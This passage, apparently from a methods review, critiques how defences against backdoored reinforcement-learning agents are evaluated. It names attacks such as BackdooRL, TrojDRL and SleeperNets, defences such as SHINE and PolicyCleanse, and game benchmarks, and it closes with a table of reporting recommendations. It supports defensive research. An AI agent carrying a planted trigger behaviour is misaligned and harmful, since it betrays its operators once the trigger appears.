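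The results lack a comparison with a clean agent that uses the same planner and faces the same triggers. If the planner raised the clean agent's win rate from 47.0% to 57.0%, then 10 of the 18.6 points that the backdoored agent gained would be a general benefit of planning, and only 8.6 would be specific to the backdoored agent. The repaired agent, which is 6.3 points better than a clean agent without the planner, would also be 3.7 points worse than a clean agent with it.

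Yu and colleagues ran each defence both with and without the trigger, which allows part of this check. In Sumo, the SHINE defence raised the triggered win rate from 15.9% to 35.8%. It also raised the untriggered win rate, from 33.0% to 37.2%, so some of the apparent repair was a general improvement in play. The recovery is 116% when measured against the undefended agent's untriggered win rate, but 93% when measured against the defended agent's.

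Recovery scores above 1 can also change the ranking of defences. Yu and colleagues measure recovery as the share of lost performance that a defence restores, and average it across environments. Against ordinary attacks, SHINE averages 1.074 and BehaviorGuard 1.054. SHINE leads because of two single-agent Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders, where it scored 1.30 and 1.38. If each environment's score were capped at 1, SHINE would average 0.96 and BehaviorGuard 0.99. Without the cap, their averages in the three competitive games are 0.99 and 1.06. SHINE's overall average also covers eight environments and BehaviorGuard's nine, because there is no SHINE result for the Atari game Seaquest.

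### When another team cannot repeat the result

Chen and colleagues left SHINE out of their Atari comparison because they could not reach its published performance, even after using the official code, exchanging emails with its first author and tuning the settings. Yu and colleagues report that SHINE works very well in Atari. In their tests, it raised the triggered agent's score in Pong from 2.1 to 17.9, above the 16.9 the agent scored without the trigger.

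These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ. Chen and colleagues planted their Atari backdoors with SleeperNets, while Yu and colleagues used TrojDRL. Chen and colleagues also stopped each Pong game after the first point and each Breakout game after 550 steps. Their backdoored agent therefore scores 22.9 in Breakout when the trigger is absent, compared with 445.3 for Yu and colleagues' agent.

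Guo and Huang also ran SHINE from its official code, but adapted it to label individual steps as normal or backdoored, so their results concern detection and cannot show whether SHINE repairs an agent. The failed attempt is a good reason to test SHINE independently in the robot games, though it involved patches on a screen and provides little evidence about triggers made of moves.

Small inconsistencies in a paper can make its results harder to reproduce. The main text of *Plan2Cleanse* gives 50 simulations per corrected move in Pong and 30 in Breakout, but the settings table swaps these numbers. The public code may show which is right. Reporting a failed reproduction, as Chen and colleagues did, is more useful than dropping the method without comment, because the next team then knows to check it.

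### Many agents, one attack

Most of the evidence for defences in competitive games comes from BackdooRL agents in Run to Goal, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. Using the same attack makes defences easier to compare, but even a test on 50 of these agents covers only one attack. PolicyCleanse detected every agent built the usual way, but none of the few that Guo and colleagues designed to fail more slowly.

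The number of separately trained agents also limits the precision of the results. Chen and colleagues used ten backdoored agents per setting and 500 random seeds. Random search on ants averaged a 58.6% success rate, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Because each search either succeeds or fails, the standard deviation across individual searches would be about 49 points, so the reported figure probably describes differences between the ten agents. If so, the average for new agents of this kind is uncertain by about 7 points. Plan2Cleanse's 36-point lead over random search is much larger than this uncertainty, but the 0.9-point difference between random search and PolicyCleanse is too small to be meaningful.

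None of the teams tested these defences on SCAB. SCAB differs from BackdooRL in the attacker's access, the planted behaviour and the games, so a defence that failed against it might have failed because of any of the three. Using BackdooRL's method to plant SCAB's short response in a robot game would be a more informative first step, because only the behaviour would change.

Most of these problems would be easy to fix with information that researchers already have or could collect in a few extra runs.

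| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses, and the value of a tie to the attacker | BackdooRL's largest drop in win rate nearly disappears when a tie counts as half a win |
| Results for clean and backdoored agents, each with and without the trigger | Odd moves can help or hurt any agent |
| Network type and training method of both groups | A detector may be responding to memory or imitation instead of a backdoor |
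| Number of searches per agent, the rule for flagging one, and false alarms under that rule | A 0.1% false alarm rate per search becomes 39% over 500 searches |
| Simulated steps and training data used by each method | Episodes and iterations differ in size, and one baseline had less than 1% of its original data |
| The defence's effect on a clean agent | Extra planning or training can look like removal of a backdoor |
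| Number of separately trained agents, and which attacks produced them | Repeated runs on the same agents say little about new ones |
| Game rules, stopping points and failed reproductions | Two papers' Breakout scores differ by a factor of about 19 |
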